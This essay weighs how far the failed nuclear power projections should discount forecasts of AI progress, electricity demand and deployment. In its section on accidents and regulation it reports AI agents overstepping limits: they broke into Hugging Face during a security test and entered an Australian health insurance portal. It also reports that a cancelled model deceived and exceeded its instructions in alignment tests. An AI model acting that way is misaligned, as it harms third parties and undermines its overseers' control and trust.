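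These problems are a good reason to discount the most ambitious plans. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants to create a factory that can produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, according to Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. That would be 52 GW a year, which is more than twice as fast as the world added nuclear capacity in its best five years and nearly the capacity of all current US data centres. At Epoch AI's average cost per gigawatt, it would cost $2.3 trillion a year. Altman was describing an aim, and using it as a forecast would repeat the nuclear agencies' mistake of treating plans as evidence.

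### The reactors that Washington State did not need

Even if AI companies can adjust quickly, the utilities that supply them cannot. A large gas plant takes about four years to plan, finance and build, an overhead transmission line usually takes more than ten, and the latest American nuclear expansion took nearly two decades. Utilities therefore need load forecasts long before anyone knows which data centres will exist. These forecasts estimate how much electricity customers in an area will demand in a given year.

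*Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, an article by the energy consultant Stephen Bessasparis in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compares these forecasts with a failure from the nuclear era. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, forecasters expected serious electricity shortages in the Pacific Northwest by the 1980s, because demand had grown by 7% a year for two decades. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency, began building five reactors and financed them partly with bonds. Growth slowed after the oil crisis, as it did elsewhere, and the agency completed only one reactor. In July 1983 it announced that it could not pay $2.25 billion of its bonds, which lost nearly 90% of their value. Some customers in the region are still paying for reactors that never produced electricity.

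Bessasparis recommends that utilities ask data-centre developers for deposits and for take-or-pay contracts, which require a customer to pay for the electricity it has promised to use even if it doesn't use it. This would put more of the risk on the companies that create it. But the Washington bonds had a similar guarantee. Dozens of local utilities had promised to pay for their share of two of the reactors even if the reactors were never finished, and a month before the default the state's supreme court ruled that the Washington utilities had never had the legal authority to promise this. A private company would not have that defence, but it could go bankrupt and be unable to pay.

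The comparison with nuclear power fits utilities closely, because they again have to decide on long-lived plants before they know what demand will be. It fits AI companies much less closely. If a utility builds a gas plant for a data centre that never opens in its area, its load forecast was wrong, but the data centre's owner may have opened it in another state.

### Counting requests for electricity

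Developers who want one site may apply to several utilities and keep only the quickest or cheapest offer, a practice that Bessasparis calls queue shopping. Suppose a company needs 1 GW and applies for it in three states. If each utility includes the request in its forecast, the forecasts will include 3 GW in total, and two of them will be wrong even if the company builds everything it planned.

After AEP Ohio tightened its requirements for data centres in 2025, requests fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that many applicants were not serious. A forecast that had counted every original request would have been more than double the capacity actually built, even if developers build everything still on the list, which they may not. The data centres that do open may also use less electricity than they requested. According to the IEA, developers often request oversized grid connections at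 first and then install their computers gradually.

Developers will not build everything they have proposed. Lovins reports that data centres in Northern Virginia had contracts for 40 GW, about eight times their existing load. He also reports that by February 2025 the Texas grid operator had requests for 99 GW from new customers of all kinds, more than the state's record peak demand. According to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, 140 proposed data centres in Britain would need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand.

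These lists are a worse guide to the future than reactor orders were in the 1970s. A reactor order committed a utility to a contract with a manufacturer, while a place in a queue may cost very little. Even so, American utilities cancelled more than half of their reactor orders. Projects under construction are a better guide, as they were for nuclear power, and they indicate a real boom, though a smaller one than the queues suggest. Pendleton and Schuessler count more than 700 American data centres under construction in March 2026, and the IEA found through satellite tracking that the capacity of data centres designed for AI had more than tripled in eighteen months.

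### How the IEA's projections have done

The IEA avoids much of the double counting because it looks at the whole world and uses expected server shipments as a key input, and each server can only go into one data centre. In April 2025 the IEA projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030*. A year later it raised the figure only slightly, to 950 TWh. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, as the agency had projected.

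This is a good start, but one year is a short test, and the errors in the nuclear projections grew with the length of the forecast.

The figure for 2030 implies growth of about 14% a year, a little slower than in 2025. For AI-focused data centres, the IEA expects consumption to triple in five years, which is about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. If it kept growing by 50% a year, it would reach 7.6 times its 2025 level by 2030. The IEA thus assumes that the boom will slow, whereas the forecasters of the 1970s extrapolated past growth in electricity demand.

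That range is wide because electricity demand is how much people use AI multiplied by how much energy each use takes, and both change very fast. A small error in either growth rate becomes a large error in the forecast after a few years. Pendleton and Schuessler cite forecasts that American data centres will use three or four times as much electricity by 2035, and others that are far more moderate. Even current capacity is hard to measure, and published estimates for China's data centres differ by a factor of fifteen, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

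### Earlier warnings about computers

People have overestimated the electricity needs of computers before. Lovins writes that in 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020, and that the country therefore had to build many more coal-fired power stations. Data centres used 4.4% in 2023. Personal computers, phones and networks add to that, but the total is far below half.

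The claim failed partly because computers became more efficient so quickly, and partly because the people who made it had a financial interest in selling coal. Lovins thinks that such claims led investors to build hundreds of unneeded power plants. He probably overstates their influence, because many American states were opening their electricity markets to competition at the time, and companies rushed to build gas plants to sell into them.

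His critique of AI forecasts, from May 2025, relies on the same two points. He expects the energy needed for a given AI task to fall by about 75% a year, while a power plant takes 20 to 30 years to pay for itself. An investor in such a plant is therefore betting that AI use will grow very fast for decades. He also thinks that forecasters extrapolate from a few places, such as Northern Virginia, to the whole country. In 2024 American electricity use grew by only 2%, and data centres' share of it rose from 4.4% to 4.5%. He found that the highest forecasts for 2030 or earlier were two to seven times the lowest, depending on who had compared them.

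Lovins's accurate forecast of total American energy use in 2000 is a reason to take him seriously on efficiency. But the last two years fit his argument less well. The IEA thinks efficiency has improved even faster than he assumed, yet AI's electricity use has grown by half in a year. When each use of AI becomes cheaper, people use it more and find new uses that were too expensive before, so efficiency alone doesn't determine how much electricity AI will need.

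He makes a stronger point about flexibility. Utilities build power plants to meet peak demand, which lasts only a few hours a year. According to a study he cites, existing plants and grids could probably supply every American data centre proposed for this decade if the data centres postponed some work or moved it elsewhere during those hours. Data centres might then use as much electricity as forecast and still need few new power plants. Companies with billions of dollars' worth of chips will be reluctant to leave them idle, but a few hours' interruption costs much less than waiting years for a grid connection.

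### Could the forecasts be too low?

There is also a good case that forecasters have underestimated demand. American electricity use has grown by more than 4% since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, more than in the previous fifteen years combined. Not all of this growth came from data centres, but forecasters used to flat demand were slow to expect any. According to the IEA, leading providers of AI models reported that their active users had tripled in a year and their revenue had increased fivefold.

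The IEA also thinks that shortages of equipment, rather than a lack of customers, make the more aggressive scenarios before 2030 unlikely. If suppliers of memory, transformers and turbines expand, it says, demand after 2030 could be higher than in its main projection. This is an important difference from the 1970s, when utilities ended up with more power plants than their customers needed. AI companies currently cannot get as many chips and grid connections as they want. But shortages also give buyers a reason to order more than they need, so some of the apparent demand for equipment may be as inflated as the queues for electricity.

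Underestimating demand can do serious harm. In August 2020, during a heat wave, Californians wanted more electricity than the grid operator had planned for, and nearly half a million people lost power over two days. Planners who remember such events will prefer high forecasts, as uranium enrichment planners did in 1975. Bessasparis recommends that they compare what each decision would cost across a range of scenarios, instead of looking for a single most likely figure. If seven out of nine scenarios require a new power plant, it is probably worth building, and the utility can insure itself against the other two.

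For now, load forecasts deserve the least trust when they are regional, extend beyond about five years and count requests to connect to the grid. The IEA's projection avoids two of these weaknesses because it is global and does not count requests. A long queue in Ohio is poor evidence that AI will disappoint, because developers can abandon most of their applications while AI use continues to grow.

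### Nuclear projections that rest on AI

The nuclear industry now counts on AI for some of its growth. ABC News reports that Rafael Grossi of the IAEA based his October outlook on electrification, AI data centres and "technology companies' appetite for reliable, carbon-free power". A month later the IEA raised its projection of 2050 nuclear capacity under current policies from 728 to 825 GW. World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026) quotes the agency listing AI and data centres among the "new demand drivers". The main reason for the increase, however, was the energy crisis that followed the war in the Middle East. The agency called this "an echo of the 1970s", the decade of the worst nuclear forecasts.

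AI's electricity use would have to grow enormously to justify the IAEA's projections on its own. A 1 GW reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 TWh a year, so 120 of them could supply all the electricity the IEA expects the world's data centres to use in 2030. In the IAEA's high case, nuclear capacity grows by about 900 GW by 2060. Data centres may use several times more electricity by then, but they can buy it from cheaper sources or ones that are faster to build.

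The pace of AI construction suits solar panels, batteries and gas better than reactors. American developers planned to add 43 GW of solar capacity and 24 GW of batteries in 2026, according to Pendleton and Schuessler. By March 2026 the large technology companies had announced nuclear deals for up to 13 GW, with start dates running to the mid-2030s. Even if every project succeeded, the reactors would cover less than 20% of the projected demand from American data centres in 2035.

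Much of the 13 GW is not new. The deals fall into the following groups:

- **Reactors already running (about 5.2 GW).** Amazon is buying electricity from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, and Meta has made long-term agreements for plants in Illinois, Ohio and Pennsylvania. One of Meta's deals saved the Illinois plant from closing in 2027.
- **Restarts and upgrades (about 1.3 GW).** Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island that closed in 2019. The accident of 1979 happened in the reactor next to it. Meta's agreements also pay for improvements that let existing reactors produce more.
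- **New designs (about 6.6 GW).** Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have made agreements with developers of small or advanced reactors, none of which operates commercially in the United States. For its largest deal in this group, Alphabet is preparing three sites without having chosen a reactor.

Only the last two groups would add capacity, and only the restart and the upgrades use technology that utilities have already proved. Pendleton and Schuessler observe that the companies prefer to be customers rather than owners, and their interest has not produced the financial backing needed for a fleet of new reactors. The companies spent $443 billion on data centres in 2025 and planned more than $700 billion for 2026, so they could afford to build reactors if they thought it worthwhile. The people most optimistic about AI do not seem to be investing much of their own money in new nuclear plants.

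The forecasts for AI and nuclear power can therefore fail together or separately. If AI falls short of its forecasts, nuclear projections will lose some of the demand they count on. If AI meets its forecasts but reactors are late again, gas, solar and batteries will supply the data centres, and only the nuclear projections will be wrong. In that case, a new nuclear shortfall would be very weak evidence about AI.

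Amazon and the reactor developer X-energy plan to build four small reactors near Richland, in Washington State, with a total capacity of 320 MW and a later expansion to almost 1 GW. Their partner, Energy Northwest, is the renamed Washington Public Power Supply System and runs the only reactor that the agency finished.

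## Could accidents, regulation or public opposition hold AI back?

People sometimes give up a technology that works and would pay for itself. If they did this with AI, forecasts could be wrong even though companies had all the chips and electricity they wanted.

AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, collects cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Its case study of nuclear power, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), sorts countries into four groups. France embraced nuclear power, and its government announced the programme without public or parliamentary debate. The United States kept its reactors but made new ones too expensive to build. Germany decided to close working reactors after the Fukushima accident. Italy shut all four of its plants after a referendum that followed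 Chernobyl, and in 2011 its voters rejected new ones by 94% to 6%.

Germany is the clearest case of restraint because it closed reactors that were already built, so construction costs cannot explain the decision. According to a study that AI Impacts cites, closing half of them raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and air pollution from the replacement plants killed about 1,100 people a year. The benefit, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, was worth about $0.2 billion a year. By one estimate, a 2010 decision to let the reactors run longer was worth €73 billion in extra profits to the utilities, but the government reversed it the next year.

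The American estimate is weaker. AI Impacts calculates that reactors built at South Korean costs would produce electricity for $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal plants. If a fifth of American electricity, about 800 TWh a year, switched from coal to nuclear power, the country would save $16 billion a year and avoid roughly 20,000 early deaths. But nobody has independently audited the Korean costs, and American utilities replaced coal mostly with natural gas. The calculation finds almost no direct saving from nuclear power over gas, so utilities that chose gas had little financial reason to build reactors instead. Most of the benefits of nuclear power would have gone to the public through cleaner air, which utilities cannot charge for. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations*, AI Impacts' review of its own cases, calls this uncertainty about who would gain the biggest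 reason to doubt them.

Restraint also explains only a small part of why the projections failed, because the error in forecasting electricity demand was much larger. But a forecast that got demand right and ignored costs, regulation and opposition would still have been too high by a factor of two.

AI Impacts looked specifically for cases of restraint, so its examples cannot show how common restraint is. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the nuclear study, concedes in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that governments leave most technologies alone. His other examples of restraint include human cloning, research on artificially cooling the planet, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. People found all of these frightening, and many now feel the same about AI.

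### Barnett's argument

In 2021 the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett gave three reasons to expect long timelines for transformative AI, meaning AI that radically speeds up economic growth. He argued that new technologies usually take decades to spread, that people overestimate how general a new AI method is, as they did with chess programs in the 1950s and 1960s, and that regulation will slow AI down, as it did nuclear power. Barnett found it hard to see how transformative AI could arrive within 50 years.

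Critics replied that Barnett could have said the same about smartphones or 3D printing, and that his three reasons did not justify a forecast of 50 years rather than five. One critic agreed that slow spread and regulation mattered but thought they added only about five years to a forecast. Barnett answered that other forecasters had left these effects out, so including them should lengthen forecasts whatever the other evidence was. Two years later he had shortened his timelines and no longer stood by parts of his argument about generality, but he still thought people underrated regulation. In 2023 he gave a 10–50% chance that governments would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

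The critics were right about the 50 years. But Barnett also pointed out that many AI forecasts assume nobody will deliberately slow AI development, and that all of these forecasts will look bad in hindsight if governments do. Kokotajlo and his colleagues attached this condition to their November forecast for 2027. Conditional forecasts are legitimate, but readers tend to forget the condition, as they did with the nuclear agencies' projections.

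Another objection to Barnett was that governments have no choice but to accept AI, because any country or company that refuses it will lose to those that don't. He replied that if this were true, no industry would be over-regulated. The profits go to the companies, while the regulator gets the blame for approving something harmful and little credit for approving something useful. This is a good answer for regulators, but it is less convincing for presidents and parliaments, who can overrule regulators and who care about economic growth and military strength.

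### From an accident to a fall in investment

Regulation held nuclear power back by raising its costs. After an accident or a gradual loss of trust, regulators demanded more of each plant. This made projects slower and more expensive, so investors put their money elsewhere. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn how to build reactors cheaply and safely, which kept reactors expensive. According to AI Impacts, American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Changes to the rules during construction were especially damaging.

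AI has already had its first public accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined in, and OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of agents misbehaving by the middle of that month. One agent had entered an Australian health insurance portal, and Information Age reported in November that the government did not find out for about three months.

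California sued OpenAI in November over the July break-in, alleging inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. Claims Journal reported, also in November, that a group of nonprofits had sued five companies to stop them from developing more advanced models. Neither case gives much indication yet of how courts will rule.

These incidents did far less harm than Chernobyl, but an accident can change policy without killing many people. The Japanese government has confirmed only one death from radiation at Fukushima. An AI accident could also make a government want more AI, if it concludes from the accident that AI is powerful. In the discussion under *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a forum post about a hypothetical AI disaster, one commenter expects new safety agencies but also vastly larger budgets for the intelligence services.

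Legal requirements for AI have hardly changed so far. In early December 2026, Transformer counted three major proposals in the US Congress to regulate the most advanced models, none of which was law. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk uses such as hiring, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. The first had been due to start within a week. European governments rarely gave the nuclear industry this kind of relief when they tightened its rules.

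Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless see strong limits on AI in dangerous tasks, citing the AI Act and US regulation of medical devices. The AI Futures Project replies that the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Both are right about their own examples, because a hospital needs approval for a diagnostic device but a company can usually update a general chatbot without permission.

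Companies have set stricter requirements for themselves. In September, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions. The decision caused little delay for OpenAI's customers. The company had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

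A delay of about a month is tiny by nuclear standards, partly because AI projects are short. Regulators could change the rules several times while a reactor was under construction, but a company can train an AI model in months and apply new rules to the next one. Legislation can also lag behind AI progress. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, one of the proposals before Congress, would take effect 18 months after it passed. At the recent pace, AI time horizons would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

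Larger delays are possible. In November, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training. The employees are mostly unnamed, and they do not make the decisions, but they know the models better than outside forecasters do. OpenAI also said that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

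### Opposition to data centres

The public has opposed data centres much more strongly than AI models. American local governments passed 173 moratoriums on data centres in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025 (Davis and Olson, 2026, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*). By early November, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres, 46 of them in favour of tighter control (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Opponents object to electricity prices, water use, noise and pollution, among other things. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom and Three Pathways*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that coalitions of people with different worries have slowed technologies before, including genetically modified crops in Europe.

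Local moratoriums have so far delayed very little construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined the projects one by one and found that moratoriums covered areas with about 21 GW of planned data centres but would probably delay only three projects, with 2.3 GW. Many of the moratoriums apply to the wrong site or permit, or come too late. The count of delayed projects leaves out a pause by the Texas environmental regulator. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW to open across the country in 2027, so the delays come to about 6% of one year's additions. Davis and Olson, writing two weeks later, give the firm's figure for 2027 as more than 50 GW, which would make the share smaller.

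But data centres that open in 2027 are a poor test of rules passed in 2026, because many of them already have their permits. Nuclear capacity also kept growing for more than a decade after orders collapsed in 1975. A fall in new applications would be a better sign, though even that could be hard to see. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that local and state governments increasingly impose restrictions before anyone has proposed a project. Developers who avoid those places won't appear in lists of delayed projects.

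For now, a developer that one county turns away can usually try the next. Opposition would matter much more if whole states joined in. New York has paused environmental permits for large data centres, and SemiAnalysis estimates that this alone has delayed nearly 1 GW. In Texas, an audit the governor ordered is adding months to the wait for a grid connection. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, but *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found governors and state legislators hesitant to follow New York.

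### Why AI may be harder to restrain than nuclear power

Rivalry is the most common reason to expect little restraint. If a country or company stops, its rivals can overtake it. Barnett compares this to tax havens. Governments would all be better off without them, but each can gain by becoming one, and the potential gain from AI is much larger. However, people made similar predictions about nuclear weapons. In 1961 the philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that only a world authority with overwhelming military power could keep the peace. No such authority exists, yet only about ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them.

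Heninger adds that research does not simply move abroad when one country restricts it. Most industries make their advances in a few cities, which need capital, skilled people and reliable laws, and other places find it much easier to copy a technology than to invent it. American rules seem to have slowed reactor research around the world, and countries that still build reactors mostly use designs from before 1970. American restrictions would have less effect on AI, because China already has developers near the frontier. An American halt would probably slow progress without stopping it.

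Germany could switch off its reactors, but a government would find it almost impossible to remove an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. Even a very strict law would therefore leave much of today's AI in use. Users would also resist such a law, because hundreds of millions of them would notice at once if their chatbot disappeared, whereas few people know or care whether their electricity comes from a reactor. Data centres could still face local opposition, since residents can use AI every day and vote against having one built nearby.

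AI also has no equivalent of the operating licence, which lets a single regulator stop a finished reactor from running. In the United States, a company can release a model when it chooses. A regulator would find it hard to know what a data centre was being used for, because training an AI model can look much like updating a search engine, as *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations* points out.

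Chips are the best substitute for a licensing point. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so governments could restrict large training runs by controlling who gets them. Such controls would weaken if algorithms kept improving. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months. At that rate, after six years a company would need less than 1% of the chips for the same result. Heninger expects algorithms to improve much more slowly during a long pause, because money and talent would leave the field. This prediction is untested, but it matters more for a pause of several decades than for forecasts of the next few years.

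### Limits on release and limits on training

The measures that people have tried or proposed would affect different kinds of forecast.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it would slow first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | A later model is on sale | Release |
| MONITOR Act: approval before an advanced model's release | Proposed in Congress | Release |
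| EU duties for high-risk uses | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Use in sensitive jobs |
| SAFE AI Act: power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft in Congress | Training |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed in Congress | Training |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit against five AI companies | Undecided | Training |
| Local moratoriums on data centres | More than 300 passed | Computing power for both |

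Limiting the release of AI models slows their deployment but may do little to slow progress in their capabilities. Austria got no electricity from Zwentendorf, the finished reactor that its voters refused to open, but an AI company can still use a model it withholds to write code and help develop the next one. According to the Axios report, OpenAI and Anthropic already have internal models far more powerful than those they sell, and their employees are debating whether to keep future ones in-house. If they did, forecasts of AI capabilities would come true even though forecasts of how many people use AI would fail.

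Over a longer period, limits on release could also slow gains in capability. Companies pay for computing power partly with customer revenue, and they learn from how customers use their models. Reactor designers lost similar experience when orders dried up. The loss would probably matter less for AI companies, because they can also learn a lot by using their models in their own research.

Limits on training slow capability growth directly and slow deployment later. Jackson reports that OpenAI has paused development of some models over safety concerns, though only at the company's own discretion. If every leading company stopped development for a year, time horizons would end that year at about a tenth of the level forecast from the recent trend. If only one company stopped, the forecasts would barely change unless it was well ahead of the others.

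Secrecy would make forecasts harder to check. METR mostly publishes time horizons for models that the public can use. If companies kept their best models private, the published trend could flatten while those models kept improving, making an accurate forecast look wrong.

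## How large a discount does the nuclear record justify?

The nuclear record justifies wider ranges for AI forecasts and some reduction in certain deployment forecasts, but it does not support a single discount for all of them. The ratio of outcome to projection ranges from a tenth to more than one, depending on the nuclear projection chosen. Applying the best-known ratio to a forecast of recent AI model progress that was already too low would have made it much less accurate.

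### How planners correct their budgets

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, helped turn Kahneman and Lovallo's outside view into a planning method called reference-class forecasting. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes how it works. A planner chooses a class of comparable past projects, finds out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The planner does not need to predict the particular strike or design fault that will delay the project, because past overruns already include the effects of such events.

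*Reference Class Forecasting*, a presentation by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, applies the method to 202 nuclear construction projects. Of 128 pressurised water reactors, the most common type, 97% went over budget. The median overrun was 47%, but the mean was 95% because some projects had very large overruns. The median for 46 boiling water reactors was 119%. By comparison, *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) lists budget increases of 3 to 44% for standard civil engineering.

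The planner then decides how much risk of an overrun to accept. A company with a $10 billion estimate for a pressurised water reactor would budget $14.7 billion if it accepted a 50% risk, and more if it wanted a lower risk. A budget that allows for the median overrun can still be far too small. For Vogtle, it would have been $20.6 billion, based on the original $14 billion estimate, but the plant cost about $35 billion.

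The choice of reference class matters even among reactors. Japanese projects had much smaller overruns than those elsewhere, and delays grew worse each decade. Oxford Global Projects suggests that planners might leave out American reactors when they estimate costs and Japanese ones when they estimate delays. Both exclusions are defensible, but a planner who wants a low cost estimate has more reason to make the first.

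The last step also requires judgement. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), planners have to consider whether their project is more or less risky than the reference class, and they can lower the correction if they show that they are unusually capable. "AI is different" is therefore a legitimate reply to the nuclear comparison if its proponents have evidence for the difference. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) also concedes that the outside view may miss unprecedented extreme outcomes, which some people expect from AI.

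A larger problem is that these 202 projects are evidence about the budgets and schedules of individual reactors. The argument about AI needs evidence about forecasts of how fast a whole technology will improve or spread, and nuclear power is only one case of that. Reference-class forecasting uses many cases to move an estimate towards the typical outcome and widen the range around it. One case suggests which direction to move the estimate, but it doesn't show how much outcomes vary.

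### Solar power and other cases

People remember the nuclear projections because they failed so badly. A reference class made up of such failures will always support a discount, whereas successes alone would support none. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, began with cost data for 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but anyone who used the remaining 53 to judge a new invention would be assuming that it would improve.

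Solar power is the obvious example of a technology that outgrew its forecast. DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018) compares the IEA's 2010 energy outlook with actual capacity in 2017. The IEA had estimated about 85 GW of solar, and the world had 402 GW. It had estimated 470 GW of nuclear, and the world had 353 GW by DW's count, which is lower than the IAEA's. The solar estimate was too low by a factor of nearly five, and the nuclear estimate was a third too high. Someone who had noticed only the nuclear error and corrected both estimates for it would have lowered the solar figure to 64 GW.

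The error continued for years. The agency's 2010 outlook projected 180 GW of solar capacity for 2024, but the world reached that level in January 2015, according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. By the end of 2025, the world had about 2,800 GW (PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026)).

*Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig 2017) traces the low solar forecasts to their predicted growth rates. Between 1998 and 2010 the IEA predicted growth of 16 to 32% a year, and the actual average was 38%. Capacity grows nearly sixfold in a decade at 19% a year and 25-fold at 38%. Even Greenpeace, which wanted solar power to succeed, published scenarios that were too low. Creutzig blames models that represented climate policy as a simple carbon price, when governments were paying generous subsidies for solar panels. Creutzig also faults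 the models for underestimating how far costs would fall with experience, about 23% for each doubling of capacity, and for assuming costs for competing technologies that were too low.

Like the IAEA, the IEA replied to its critics that its scenarios are not forecasts. It may still be too cautious about solar power. In its 2025 outlook, the world adds an average of 540 GW of solar capacity a year until 2035, according to pv magazine, but the world added more than 600 GW in 2025. Solar growth has to slow at some point, though, and a forecaster who assumed that the IEA would always underestimate it could be wrong, like anyone who expected in 2010 that the IAEA would keep raising its nuclear projections.

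### Forecasts chosen in advance

A fairer test scores every forecast on a list written before the outcomes were known. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast. They judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The share was about 80% in computing and communications and below about half in every other field.

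The pervasive use of computers by businesses was among the best-rated forecasts, while human hibernation and excavation with nuclear explosives were among the worst. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) interprets this as extreme overconfidence, though he notes that many of the forecasts were too ambiguous to score cleanly. A reader in 1967 who halved Kahn and Wiener's stated confidence would have been about right on average, but far too sceptical about computers.

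Albright thinks computing was easier to forecast because its capabilities had been rising and its costs falling for years, and both trends were visible in 1967. This is useful, but a long trend is not enough by itself, since electricity demand had also followed one for decades until 1973. Better performance combined with lower cost is more informative. Nuclear power lacked that combination, because reactors were becoming more expensive while forecasters extrapolated how many would be built. Modern AI has both trends, whereas the field's founders had no measured trend in machine intelligence to extrapolate.

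*The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) gives an example of why forecasters should treat deployment separately from technical feasibility. Kay wrote that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but that people did not want them. A forecaster in 1967 could have predicted the technology correctly and still been wrong about whether stores would use it.

The broadest collection of forecasts gives less support for a general discount. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took forecasts of ten years or more from 16 publications, including Kahn and Wiener's book, and checked 435 of them. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the predicted interval, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late. About 35% succeeded, and as a group the forecasts were as likely to put the date too early as too late.

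The finding about dates probably makes the forecasts look less optimistic than they were, because an event that has never happened has no date to compare with the prediction. Still, the publications cover many subjects, and Open Philanthropy chose them for their rigour and relevance. Mullins also found that forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and those from expert opinion 16%, though all the expert forecasts came from a single publication.

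### Small units and large projects

Solar panels and reactors both make electricity, so the market they were sold into doesn't explain why their forecasts erred in opposite directions. In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) suggest that the explanation is unit size. They call a technology granular if people buy it in many small, cheap units, like solar panels or electric bicycles, and lumpy if it comes in a few large, expensive ones, like nuclear plants.

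Granular energy technologies, which come in small units such as solar panels, spread faster from 1% to 50% of their market than large ones such as reactors. Fewer buyers need special financing, and each purchase risks less money. Companies also learn faster because they repeat the same work thousands of times. In data on 350 power projects, Wilson and colleagues found that the risk of cost overruns tended to rise with project size for nuclear, hydroelectric and thermal plants, but to fall for solar and wind farms, which builders assemble from standard parts. A forecaster who assumed the same growth and learning for both kinds of technology would overestimate reactors and underestimate solar panels.

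However, unit cost accounts for only about 22% of the variation in how long technologies took to spread, and unit size for about a third of the variation in learning rates. Cars are small but were slow to spread because they needed roads and changed how people organised their lives. Wilson and colleagues also warn that small units have an advantage only where they can replace large ones and where buyers have the infrastructure to use them.

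The study covered only energy technologies, but its distinction between small and large units is helpful for AI, which involves both. A chatbot subscription is a very small unit. A chip is fairly small, and companies install chips by the thousand. A transmission line is large and hard to divide. A hospital's decision to reorganise its radiology department around AI is too, even if the software is cheap. Robotaxis, like cars, are a mixed case, because each vehicle is a small unit but each new city needs depots, staff and permission. On this account, forecasts of AI subscriptions are more likely to be too low, as solar forecasts were, and forecasts that AI will transform whole institutions are more likely to be too high, as nuclear forecasts were.

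### Two ways to calculate the discount

Someone who accepts the nuclear comparison anyway could apply a level discount, the simplest kind, which multiplies the forecast quantity by the past ratio of outcome to forecast. For Goodman and Krymm's projection for 2000, that ratio is 350/3,600, or about 0.10.

A growth discount corrects the rate of growth instead. Goodman and Krymm started from 92 GW in 1975, so their projection implied growth of 15.8% a year. Actual growth was 5.5% a year. Because growth compounds, the ratio should use logarithms:

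*G* = ln(actual ÷ starting value) / ln(projected ÷ starting value)

Here that is ln(350/92) / ln(3,600/92) = 1.34/3.67, or about 0.36. To correct another forecast, one raises its projected growth factor to the power *G*:

corrected forecast = starting value × (forecast ÷ starting value)^*G*

If *G* is 0.36, a forecast of tenfold growth becomes a forecast of 2.3-fold growth. The table shows both discounts for each year in Goodman and Krymm's projections.

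| Year | Projected (GW) | Actual (GW) | Level discount | Growth discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 255 | 134 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 1985 | 663 | 247 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 1990 | 1,355 | 319 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 2000 | 3,600 | 350 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

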